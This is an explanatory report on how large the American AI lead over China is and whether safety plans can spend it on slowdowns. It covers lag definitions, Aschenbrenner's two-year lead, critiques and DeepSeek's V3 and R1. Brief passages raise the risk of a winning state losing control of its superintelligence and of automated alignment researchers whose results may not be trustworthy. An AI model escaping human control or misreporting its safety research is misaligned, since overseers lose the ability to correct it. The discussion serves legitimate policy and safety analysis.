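# The American AI lead over China: what safety strategies assumed and what was measured

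## What a national AI lead is and how it could pay for safety

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the American companies have been ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier of capability between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Several well-known plans for making advanced AI safe depend on this lead. They anticipate a period when AI systems gain power faster than researchers learn to control them, and they rely on the leading country being free to slow down at that point. Without a lead, according to these plans, slowing down could hand the technology to a less careful rival. A practical question for each plan is how many months the leader could slow down before a rival caught up.

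The extra time would go mostly into alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. In the June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a leader could "cash in" parts of its lead, for instance by delaying six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI does AI research and progress becomes much faster) or by moving a large share of computing power from building stronger models to alignment research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland argued that making the risk very small requires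 many years of slowdown.

The main American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX's AI division also train large models. Four Chinese developers come up repeatedly: DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM). The Chinese companies release many of their best models as open-weight, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter the model. The leading American companies mostly sell access to their best models and keep the parameters secret.

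### Four meanings of "lead"

For a slowdown, the most useful meaning of "lead" is the lag, the number of months between one country reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two versions in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking lag is the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level, and the forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Analysts usually publish the backward-looking figure because they can compute it from existing models, while the forward-looking one requires assumptions about the follower's chips, talent and rate of progress. But a government deciding whether to pause needs the forward-looking figure, because it needs to know how far the rival still has to go.

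Either kind of lag also varies by capability. A follower may catch up in writing software and remain well behind in mathematics. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard criticizes general talk of leading in AI on these grounds, asking which capabilities the leader leads in, by how much and for how long.

A second meaning is the score gap, the difference between the scores of two countries' best models on the same test at one date. It is measured in points or per cent and can't be converted directly into months. Suppose that on a test scored from 0 to 100 the leader's best model gets 90 and the rival's gets 87. Models have nearly solved this test, so further points come slowly, and the leader needed nine months to climb from 87 to 90. The score gap is three points and the lag is nine months. On a newer test the leader gets 60 and the rival 35, but the leader scored 35 only two months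 ago, before a change in training methods. The score gap is 25 points and the lag is two months. Journalists would probably report from the first test that China had almost caught up and from the second that America had a commanding lead, and both reports would mislead someone planning a pause.

The time lag and the performance gap can also change separately. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* says that Chinese systems match the best American ones some number of months later, and that the performance gap at any given time is smaller than it was before. The smaller gap alone is not enough to tell whether the lag has shortened.

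The third meaning is the lead in compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Compute is an input, and a country can have much more of it while being only modestly ahead in AI. For example, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts a Chinese lag of only three to six months despite a five-to-one American advantage in compute, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. Progress at the frontier depends on how much compute a single project can concentrate.

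Finally, unreleased models have a lead over released ones. Companies use new models internally before launching them, and outside testers mostly see only what companies choose to launch. As scaling01 notes, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company launched it on April 7. A comparison of released models cannot show whether American or Chinese companies hold models back for longer. It understates the American lead if American companies do, and overstates it if Chinese companies do.

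These quantities can describe a country or a single company, and the difference matters for safety plans. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If a leading US company slows down alone, its American competitors will therefore catch up before Chinese companies do. American companies can use the national lead for safety only if they slow down together, whether by agreement or because the law requires it.

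### Safety slack

The amount of delay that a lead allows is its safety slack: how long the leader could hold back before the rival draws level or comes closer than the leader will accept. With every term in months, the calculation is

safety slack = lead − reserve − losses to theft and copying

The lead in this formula is the lag in months, ideally the forward-looking lag. Using a score gap or a compute ratio instead requires converting it into months first, which adds uncertainty.

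The reserve is the part of the lead that the leader chooses not to use up. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* gives one reason to keep a reserve. It summarizes a draft plan for a safety-minded AI company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its nearest competitor, American or foreign. Under this plan, the company pauses at a chosen level of capability, makes its AI systems trustworthy enough to take over managing further AI development, and then hands that work to them. The pause uses up most of the lead, but some has to remain because the AI systems also need time to proceed carefully after the handoff. A reserve also protects a leader that has overestimated its lead, since an estimate of seven months could be off by several months.

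Theft and copying shrink the lead before the leader can use it. The worst case is theft of a model's weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. Aschenbrenner argued that China could use stolen weights to begin its own intelligence explosion, and could reach superintelligence first if it also took less care. Stolen research methods would do less immediate damage, but he expected them to be enough for China to match American capabilities. The third term should include only further losses, because a measured lag already reflects whatever Chinese developers have taken so far.

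Epoch AI measured an average lead of seven months over 2023 to 2025. If the leader keeps two of those months in reserve and nothing leaks, it can delay for five months. A leak that saves the rival three months of work would cut the delay to two months, and theft of the leader's best model would probably leave no time for delay. The size of the lead is also uncertain. The gaps Epoch AI recorded ranged from four to 14 months, which would allow delays of two to 12 months with the same reserve.

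A month of delay here means a month of progress forgone, which can differ from a calendar month. If the leader moves enough people and chips to safety research to halve its rate of progress, five months of slack will last ten calendar months. A company can also postpone one part of its work without losing much progress. Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026 while its other research continued, and Lifland reports a model estimate that this pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a delay uses up little of the lead but also adds little time for alignment.

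### Independent rivals and copying rivals

The subtraction above assumes that the rival keeps going at full speed while the leader waits. This is true of an independent rival, whose progress comes from its own research and chips. Such a rival gains a month for every month the leader gives up, so five months of slack allow at most five months of delay. Amodei accepted this picture in an interview with ChinaTalk. Asked about laws to restrain AI risks, he said the objection that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down was "absolutely correct", and concluded that the United States has to stay ahead while also guarding against the dangers of its own systems.

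By contrast, a rival that progresses mainly by copying the leader's models and methods has less new material to copy when the leader slows down. The main technique is distillation, in which a developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, explains that the stronger model can also write training data, clean existing data or grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems. None of this requires access to the stronger model's weights. In CNAS's view, these methods help make China "an even faster follower".

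Suppose the leader slows to half its usual rate of progress, with the same seven-month lead and two-month reserve. An independent rival gains half a month each month, so it reaches the reserve after ten months, draws level after 14 and then moves ahead. A rival that only reproduces what the leader had seven months earlier gains just as quickly for the first seven months, because it is still copying models the leader built at full speed. After that it copies the slower progress, and the lead settles at three and a half months' worth of progress at the old rate. This is still more than the reserve, so the leader can continue at half speed indefinitely.

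A complete halt gives a less comfortable result, because the copying rival still has seven months of existing models to work through. It reaches the reserve after five months, as an independent rival would, and draws level after seven, when it has nothing left to copy. A leader therefore benefits more from a rival's dependence on copying by slowing down early and gradually than by racing ahead and stopping at the last moment. The *Distillation* roadmap makes a similar recommendation for a world in which Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked models and algorithms. An early slowdown would then be "basically free", and American companies might do best to match the pace that China could manage by itself.

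In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report his view that Chinese progress "largely piggybacks on US progress", so that slowing the United States slows China too. The essay *America First* reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively, suggesting that a slowdown might not need a treaty if US companies alone can set the pace of the frontier. But it calls this argument speculation, and notes that Chinese laboratories have pioneered several techniques that American laboratories now use.

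There is good evidence of large-scale copying. According to Anthropic figures that CNAS cites, three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) generated more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. Companies under heavy competitive pressure would be unlikely to do this if it didn't help them. But the volume of copying does not show how many months it saves, and CNAS concedes that nobody can yet measure this. A proper test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not settle the question either, because there are two possible explanations for the results. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, where distillation may work best, but a company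 short of chips would also choose to develop these skills first.

China's AI progress most likely comes partly from independent work and partly from copying. Treating it as fully independent therefore gives a cautious estimate of the slack. Any additional time depends on how much of the progress comes from copying, which analysts have so far only guessed at.

A rival that distills American models can learn only from the models it can query. If American companies withheld their new models and kept improving them internally, they could slow that rival without slowing themselves, and their lead would grow. But they would still develop dangerous capabilities just as soon, so the larger lead would help with safety only if they then gave up some of it to take more time on safety work.

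### Measured, forecast, required and targeted leads

Figures for the American lead also differ in kind. Epoch AI's seven months is a measured lead, calculated from the results of existing models. The three to six months in *Why America Wins* is a forecast. Other figures are required leads, meaning the lead a plan needs in order to work. These include Aschenbrenner's suggestion of two years and the figures in Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which sorts strategies by the time available for safety work. Plan B needs one to three years, which the US government would have to secure, while Plan C relies on a leading company's own lead of two to nine months.

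A targeted lead is one that a policy is meant to produce. Anthropic has written that it may be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if the United States and its allies act against distillation and evasion of export controls, the US rules that restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Each lead in the cases below is labeled as measured, forecast, required or targeted. Only a measured lead is time that the leader has already gained. A plan that subtracts its reserve from a target of 24 months may show a large safety slack, but the leader cannot use any of it until the policy has worked.

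## Situational Awareness and the two-year lead

The two-year figure comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page series of essays. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company dismissed him in spring 2024. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models would do the work of an AI researcher. Hundreds of millions of copies could then automate AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into one year. He expected this to produce superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, by about 2030. His case for a large lead over China depends on progress being this fast.

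### From military advantage to a healthy lead

Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would decide wars. He compares the advantage it would give to that of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year would then bring at least ten years of progress, so a lead of two or three years would reproduce the Gulf War gap. He thinks this lead would be enough to disarm even a nuclear power. Better sensors would find its submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and missile defenses would intercept any missiles it still managed to launch.

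He then rejects a treaty as a way out of the race. He worries about "breakout", in which one party secretly restarts the forbidden work and gets far ahead before anyone can respond. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s could withstand cheating because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a crash program to build more would not have upset the balance. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, since the first country to build a few would dominate the others. Aschenbrenner thinks a ban on superintelligence would be unstable for the same reason. If a lead of a few months brings total superiority, each side will be tempted to cheat and will fear that the other already is.

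He therefore sees the main hope, and perhaps the only one, in an alliance of democracies with a "healthy lead, say 2 years". Rivals that are nearly level would race through the intelligence explosion for fear of each other, while a coalition two years ahead would have time to slow down. In *IV. The Project*, his chapter on a government-led AI program, he adds that Western laboratories would have to coordinate to slow down. Once an American victory was clear, the United States would offer China a deal modeled on nuclear nonproliferation. China would give up its own superintelligence project and accept safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference.

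### What the two years mean

Aschenbrenner's plan requires a two-year lead, but he does not say that the United States had one in 2024. He makes only one dated comparison of American and Chinese models, in a footnote. He writes that Yi-Large, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, seemed to be in GPT-4's class on a public leaderboard where users vote between anonymous answers. OpenAI had released GPT-4 over a year earlier. One pair of models on one leaderboard is weak evidence, but counting back to GPT-4's release suggests a lag of a little more than a year, well short of the lead he considered healthy.

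Aschenbrenner expected the lead to grow. Laboratories had published most of their methods until a couple of years earlier, but the leading American ones had since stopped. He thought the advances they were now keeping to themselves could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. He estimated that the compute used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms contributed about as much again, for a combined growth of roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a rival with equal chips and algorithms a tenth as efficient would be about one year behind, and only the 100-fold advantage would amount to a two-year lead.

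The two-year lead depended on secrecy. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the chapter on security, Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest, unless they greatly improved their security. He disagreed with people who argued that stolen secrets would be of little use without the tacit knowledge of those who discovered them. He thought Chinese engineers already knew how to manage large training runs, and that someone could explain the missing recipe in an hour-long call.

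With the algorithms, he wrote, China "can be competitive" by outbuilding the United States. It could already make 7-nanometer chips, which he judged to be two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar. It had also added about as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the entire United States has. He compared dismissing China in 2024 to dismissing Google when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, since Google was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

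Security measures would also slow American research, and Aschenbrenner thinks a 10% slowdown would be worth accepting to keep results from leaking. Over two years, that would mean losing about 2.4 months of progress. Delaying those measures could set research back much further. If models able to automate AI research arrive before the laboratories can protect them, the United States will have to choose between continuing, at the risk of handing them to China, and waiting until the protection is ready. Any pause for alignment would add to that wait.

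Aschenbrenner writes that a two-month lead leaves "no margin at all for safety" and that a lead of one to two years gives a reasonable margin. He does not discuss leads of three to 11 months, the range that includes Epoch AI's average. He also does not derive the two-year figure from a list of safety tasks and the time each would take. In his footnote to the figure, he only points out how large a difference in capability two years would represent.

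### The cost of a six-month delay

Besides the six-month delay, Aschenbrenner considers a three-month one in *The Project*, where he imagines officials wondering whether to postpone a training run because their alignment measurements have become ambiguous. The table subtracts both delays from several possible leads, assuming an independent rival and no leaks.

| Lead before the delay | Where the figure comes from | After three months | After six months |
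|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Aschenbrenner's healthy lead (required) | 21 months ahead | 18 months ahead |
| 12 months | Low end of his reasonable margin (required) | 9 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| 7 months | Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025 (measured) | 4 months ahead | 1 month ahead |
| 4 months | Epoch AI's smallest gap in that period (measured) | 1 month ahead | 2 months behind |
| 2 months | His example of a lead with no margin | 1 month behind | 4 months behind |

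A country 24 months ahead could take the six-month delay twice and still have a 12-month lead. A country seven months ahead could take it once and keep a one-month lead, which is so short that Aschenbrenner would expect a reckless race. A leader would need to start more than eight months ahead to keep a lead of more than two months after one delay, and 18 months ahead to keep a lead of 12.

The delay could also yield more research than its length suggests. If automated researchers did a decade's work in a year, six months would produce five years of ordinary research. That holds only if they are as productive at alignment as at making models more capable, and if people can trust their results. In *The Leopold Model* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was "deeply skeptical" that handing the work to AI researchers would avoid the hard parts of alignment. He put the chance of solving alignment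 at about 40% with several extra years and good conditions, and at perhaps 10% with little time, though he said he held these numbers loosely. He also pointed out that developers may not recognize the dangerous model in advance, and so could pause at the wrong moment.

### If a lead of months is decisive

Aschenbrenner's argument against a treaty assumes that a lead of months would be decisive, yet his safety plan involves giving up months of that lead. He calls it plausible that "mere months" would decide the contest if the intelligence explosion is fast. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with much else in the essays, thought this about 90% likely if superintelligence is possible.

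A leader two years ahead gives up little by pausing six months for safety, because if a few months are enough to win, the remaining 18 are more than enough. With a seven-month lead, Aschenbrenner's advice to pause conflicts with his claim about the value of a few months. The six months spent on safety could be the ones that would have secured victory, and if the real lead was five months, the pause would put the rival ahead with the decisive advantage. Officials who believed his claim would have strong reasons to refuse the delay he recommends. His two-year figure makes more sense given this risk, because a government needs a lead long enough to spend part of it without staking the contest on the accuracy of an intelligence estimate.

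Mowshowitz argues that a lead improves safety only if the leader is confident enough to use it and the time gained turns a failure into a success. He therefore sees the strategy as working in a "narrow window", since the leader will have taken risks to build a large lead it did not need if alignment proves easy, and the lead makes no difference if alignment is too hard to solve in the time available.

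The amount of military advantage lost in a pause also depends on its timing. A few months decide the contest only when progress is extremely fast, so the leader would lose less by pausing before the intelligence explosion than in the middle of it. But during an earlier pause, there would be fewer capable AI systems to help with alignment, and nobody could yet test safety methods on the most dangerous models. Mowshowitz gave a probability of about 60% that a solution, if one exists, requires time near the end. If he is right, the leader has to pause when a delay would lose the most military advantage.

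### Whether China would accept the deal

Aschenbrenner expects China to negotiate once it knows it cannot win. He recognizes that it might instead make a last attempt to sabotage the American project, and gives this as one reason to offer terms. In another footnote he predicts that all sides will have strong incentives to disable enemy computing clusters before one side gains a permanent lead.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that these incentives follow from his own assumptions. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm its rivals, then China, which wants to survive, should treat the American project as an existential threat. It might attack data centers and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, and would have to do so before the project succeeded. A large nuclear exchange would be as bad for China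 as losing the race, but Chinese leaders might judge that a limited attack would stay limited and prefer that risk to permanent American dominance.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways a country could race without a serious risk of war: its rival doesn't understand what superintelligence means, the project stays secret, or the rival believes it can still win. China has a reason to keep competing peacefully while it is seven months behind and hopes to catch up, but it would lose that hope if it were two years behind. The lead that gives the United States time for safety work therefore also gives China more reason to use force, and a six-month pause before superintelligence arrives gives China six more months to act.

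China would also have to trust the offer. The United States would be promising not to use superintelligence against a country that could no longer defend itself, and Aschenbrenner does not explain what would hold a later American government to that promise. He himself objected to treaties on the grounds that the temptation to break them would be too great. An offer made while China could still catch up might be more credible, because China would have some means of responding if the United States broke its word, but China would also have less need to accept it.

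Katzke and Futerman favor an agreement not to build superintelligence at all. Aschenbrenner treats the race as something close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which both sides would most like mutual restraint and each races only because it expects the other to. Their view differs because they count the dangers to the winner. A state that wins may start a war on the way, lose control of its superintelligence, or have its government taken over by the few people who control the system. If leaders in both countries believed in these dangers, secretly breaking the agreement would look much less attractive.

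Each side would still need to verify that the other was keeping the agreement. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This is the weakest part of their case, since companies develop their most advanced models as commercial products in commercial data centers. *Panda vs. Eagle*, an essay that accepts much of Aschenbrenner's analysis, likewise concludes that cooperation with China would serve American interests better than rivalry, partly because people may be unable to control AI that matches human abilities.

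Some critics believe that the essays make a race more likely. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner presents his story of national survival as a description of events that it helps to bring about. The concern is that a public American drive for a two-year lead could persuade Beijing to begin its own national effort, which would shorten the lead. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, warned that leaders who expect an existential contest to end within a few years could justify almost anything to win it. He thought that powerful AI was further away and that the extra time would allow for safety research and diplomacy. His argument for a later date relied partly on the claim that language models cannot reason, which has since become hard to defend.

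### How the China forecasts held up

Chinese companies stayed competitive, as Aschenbrenner had warned. In 2024, Mowshowitz saw only a 50% chance that China or any other country would become a serious rival unless the United States deliberately halted. Later reviewers have mostly debated how China stayed competitive.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), which judges the forecasts on evidence up to May 2026, concludes that Aschenbrenner was right that American methods would spread but wrong about how they would spread. It says that he predicted the theft of model weights, but that the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced the methods from published papers and by reverse engineering, at a fraction of American budgets. In fact, he considered stolen algorithmic secrets the most likely route and thought that GPT-4's weights would be of little use to China. The criticism still largely holds, because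 better security at the laboratories would not prevent a competitor from reading papers or studying models that anyone can use. It is harder to rule out a significant role for theft, since successful espionage may stay hidden for years.

Aschenbrenner also expected open-weight models to lag "a couple years behind" the best proprietary ones. Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, called this Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, putting DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max only three to six months behind. Edison gives no method for the estimate and acknowledges that AI probably wrote more than 30% of the text. In the comments, Nick Laing objected that open models were still far behind and that investment in the leading companies showed that investors expected their advantage to last. Edison agreed that the margin for calling the forecast a clear miss was not huge, and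 promised to reopen the verdict if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two consecutive generations of models.

Edison also argues that if a nearly equivalent open model appears a few months later, securing the laboratories "buys time, not denial". This does less damage to Aschenbrenner's safety plan than to his hopes of keeping the technology from China, because the plan needs time. But a gap of three to six months would be gone by the end of Aschenbrenner's six-month delay.

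Most of the measures Aschenbrenner thought would secure a longer lead had not happened by May 2026. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds that the American laboratories had not merged into a national project by then and the democracies had not formed an AI coalition. The US government had also loosened its export controls, announcing in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China in exchange for a 25% charge on the revenue. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so those forecasts could still come true.

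Aschenbrenner also expected "extraordinary efforts" from the Chinese Communist Party once it understood what was at stake. Readers who commented on Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026), an evaluation for which Anthropic's model Claude did most of the analysis, saw little sign of such efforts. One described the Chinese laboratories as followers that mainly distill other companies' models, and suggested that cheap copying might make an arms race unnecessary. Another thought the laboratories had become much more competitive since 2024, even allowing for distillation, but noted that their funding was tiny by American standards. Beijing was even holding back imports of H200 chips, apparently to help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

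If these readers are right, China had not mobilized when Epoch AI measured a gap of several months. If Beijing launched a crash program during an American slowdown, each month of delay could shrink the American lead by more than a month.

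## DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and the revised estimates of 2025

China unsettled American ideas about the lead without a crash program. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on most tests. DeepSeek said the final training run cost less than $6 million. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, which performed nearly as well as o1, OpenAI's model for reasoning at length before answering. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and American commentators began arguing about how far behind China was and whether the export controls had failed.

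### How DeepSeek built V3

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it therefore takes far less computation than training a model of the same size that uses all its parameters for every token.

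*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the approach to a 2020 Google translation system and notes that DeepSeek published a paper on its own version in January 2024, almost a year before V3. DeepSeek's achievement was to make the approach cheaper. Routers tend to overuse a few experts, and developers usually correct this with a penalty during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus in the router's selection, lowering it when the expert was overused and raising it when the expert was underused. V3 also compresses the record of earlier text it keeps in memory as it writes, and DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

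Some of the engineering compensated for slow links between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which Nvidia had designed with slower links to comply with the American export rules of 2022. Chips in a large training run must exchange data constantly, so slow links can leave them idle. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that its chips did most of their communicating while they were computing. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had noticed early on that developers could work around the slower links in training. The US government banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023.

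### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek reports 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3, where a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. It did not publish what it had paid for the chips and instead assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

About 96% of this went to pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which took just under two months. According to DeepSeek's own technical report, the total excludes the company's earlier research and its trial runs with different designs and data.

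These omissions matter because many people compared the $6 million, the cost of one training run, with the billions that American companies spend on all their work. Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. If the reports were right, V3's final run used about 4% of the company's chips for two months. For a like-for-like comparison, Amodei said that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

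V3 was still cheaper, but Amodei argued that its cost was at best on the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold each year, so a year after Sonnet and GPT-4o, a company should have been able to train an equally good model for a third or a quarter of the price. V3 was not quite as good, which he judged should have halved its cost again, making one-eighth of the earlier cost normal. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits his description of what Sonnet cost. The calculation is rough, since he would not give Sonnet's exact cost and the final halving was his own judgment, but V3 would have to be several times cheaper to break from the trend.

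### How R1 learned to reason

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek made the experimental one, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base version of V3. It gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check, and had it write 16 answers to each. The program awarded points for a correct result and for setting the reasoning out in the required format, but did not grade the reasoning itself. DeepSeek then scored each answer against the others in its group:

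advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that four of the 16 answers are correct and earn one point each, leaving aside the points for format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers like the four correct ones more likely and answers like the other 12 less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. An older method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer is going. Comparing answers within a group makes that second model unnecessary.

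Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it checked its work more often. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument.

For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on several thousand readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and trained the base model on all of these. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek puts the cost of this training, including R1-Zero, at $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3's final run.

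Amodei had guessed that R1 was "probably very cheap" to make once V3 existed, and found it much less interesting than V3. Companies had only just begun spending on this kind of reinforcement learning, so several with a good base model could make large gains with small sums. He expected this to end soon, as spending on this training rose to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion of the essay on the LessWrong forum, objected that he had passed over R1-Zero. The team behind the ARC Prize, a contest for AI reasoning, considered R1-Zero much more important than R1. The commenter asked whether the large American laboratories already knew that reinforcement learning alone could do so much, or whether Amodei was playing it down.

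R1-Zero also bears on how much China's progress depends on copying. Its reinforcement learning used no worked solutions from a stronger model, and OpenAI showed o1's users only the final answers, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected o1's reasoning. DeepSeek also says that V3's training text ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI launched the first version of o1. But it acknowledges that the web pages in that text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. OpenAI claimed to have evidence of deliberate distillation, and Amodei took no position. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, it mainly learned from o1 that the approach worked, and an American slowdown would not have taken that knowledge away.

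### A ledger of releases, December 2024 to July 2025

The simplest way to estimate the lag is to count the months between each Chinese model's release and the release of an American model it roughly matched. The last column of the table subtracts a two-month reserve from this lag, assuming an independent rival and no leaks.

| Chinese model | American model it roughly matched | Months between | Delay allowed |
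|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | about 7 | about 5 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 20, 2025 | o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | a little over 4 | a little over 2 months |
| Qwen3-235B, by May 2025 | o1, December 2024 | about 5 | about 3 months |
| Kimi K2, by July 12, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, May 22, 2025 | under 2 | none |

V3 beat the May version of GPT-4o on 20 of the 22 tests in DeepSeek's comparison. GPT-4o scored higher on recalling facts in English and on answering questions about long documents.

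R1's lag is harder to estimate. R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's preview of o1, a lag of a little over four months, but it was probably the better model. Even V3 had scored higher than o1-preview on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and R1 did better still. R1 can also be compared with the version of o1 dated December 17, 2024, only 34 days before R1. DeepSeek took that version's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble getting access from mainland China. R1 matched it in mathematics and competitive programming, scoring 79.8% against 79.2% on the AIME. It was behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%), and well behind on recalling facts (30.1% against 47.0%). R1 therefore falls between the two versions of o1, which puts its lag by release date at one to four months.

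Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the largest Qwen3 model with several American ones on 23 tests. The model beat o1 on 17 of them, so o1 is a reasonable model to measure the gap against. It also beat Google's newer Gemini 2.5 Pro on eight, and a comparison based only on those eight could give a gap of about two months.

Moonshot's K2 had a trillion parameters but, unlike R1 and Qwen3, was not specially trained to reason at length. It solved 65.8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. The Decoder, a technology news site, placed it just behind Claude Sonnet 4 and well ahead of GPT-4.1, which scored 54.6%. Moonshot wrote more cautiously in *Kimi K2* (2025) that its model was "closing the gap" with Anthropic's.

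### Why pairs of releases flatter the follower

Much of the apparent decline in the American lead, from seven months to less than two in about half a year, comes from the choice of models compared in the ledger.

The lag between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek's V3 can be put at two, six, or seven to ten months, depending on which versions and dates are compared. Companies often update a model under the same name, and comparing with the latest version makes the gap look shorter than comparing with the first version to reach the follower's level. DeepSeek tested V3 against the Sonnet version dated October 22, 2024, about two months before V3 came out. Anthropic had released the original Sonnet in June, six months before V3. Amodei used training dates instead. He wrote in late January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier, while DeepSeek had trained V3 in November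 and December. He therefore described V3 as close to American models "7-10 months older".

Even Amodei's figure may be too low, because a model that is only "close to" another is still behind it. He thought Sonnet was still clearly ahead on many tests and especially in practical programming, and put V3 behind by a factor of about two in effective training cost. He did not express that factor in months, but his other estimates allow a rough conversion. If costs fall fourfold a year and spending stays the same, a factor of two represents six months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a couple of months after R1's release, he added that spending on models was growing about tenfold a year. Including that growth reduces the six months to a little over two. Adding two to six months to his original figure would put V3 nine to 16 months behind.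 Amodei warned that such averages ignore models' different strengths, so this range is only a rough indication of how much "close to" could understate the gap.

The choice of tests has an even larger effect on the estimate for K2. Moonshot compared it only with models that were not reasoning at length, which is a fair way to judge K2's design but leaves out the strongest American models of the time. On GPQA Diamond, *Kimi K2* reports a score of 75.1%, almost exactly what the December 2024 version of o1 had achieved. By this measure, K2 was about seven months behind, and a leader that kept two months of its lead in reserve could have delayed for five months instead of none. This estimate rests on one test, and K2 would have scored higher with the ability to reason at length, but the estimate does compare K2 with the best models American companies had released.

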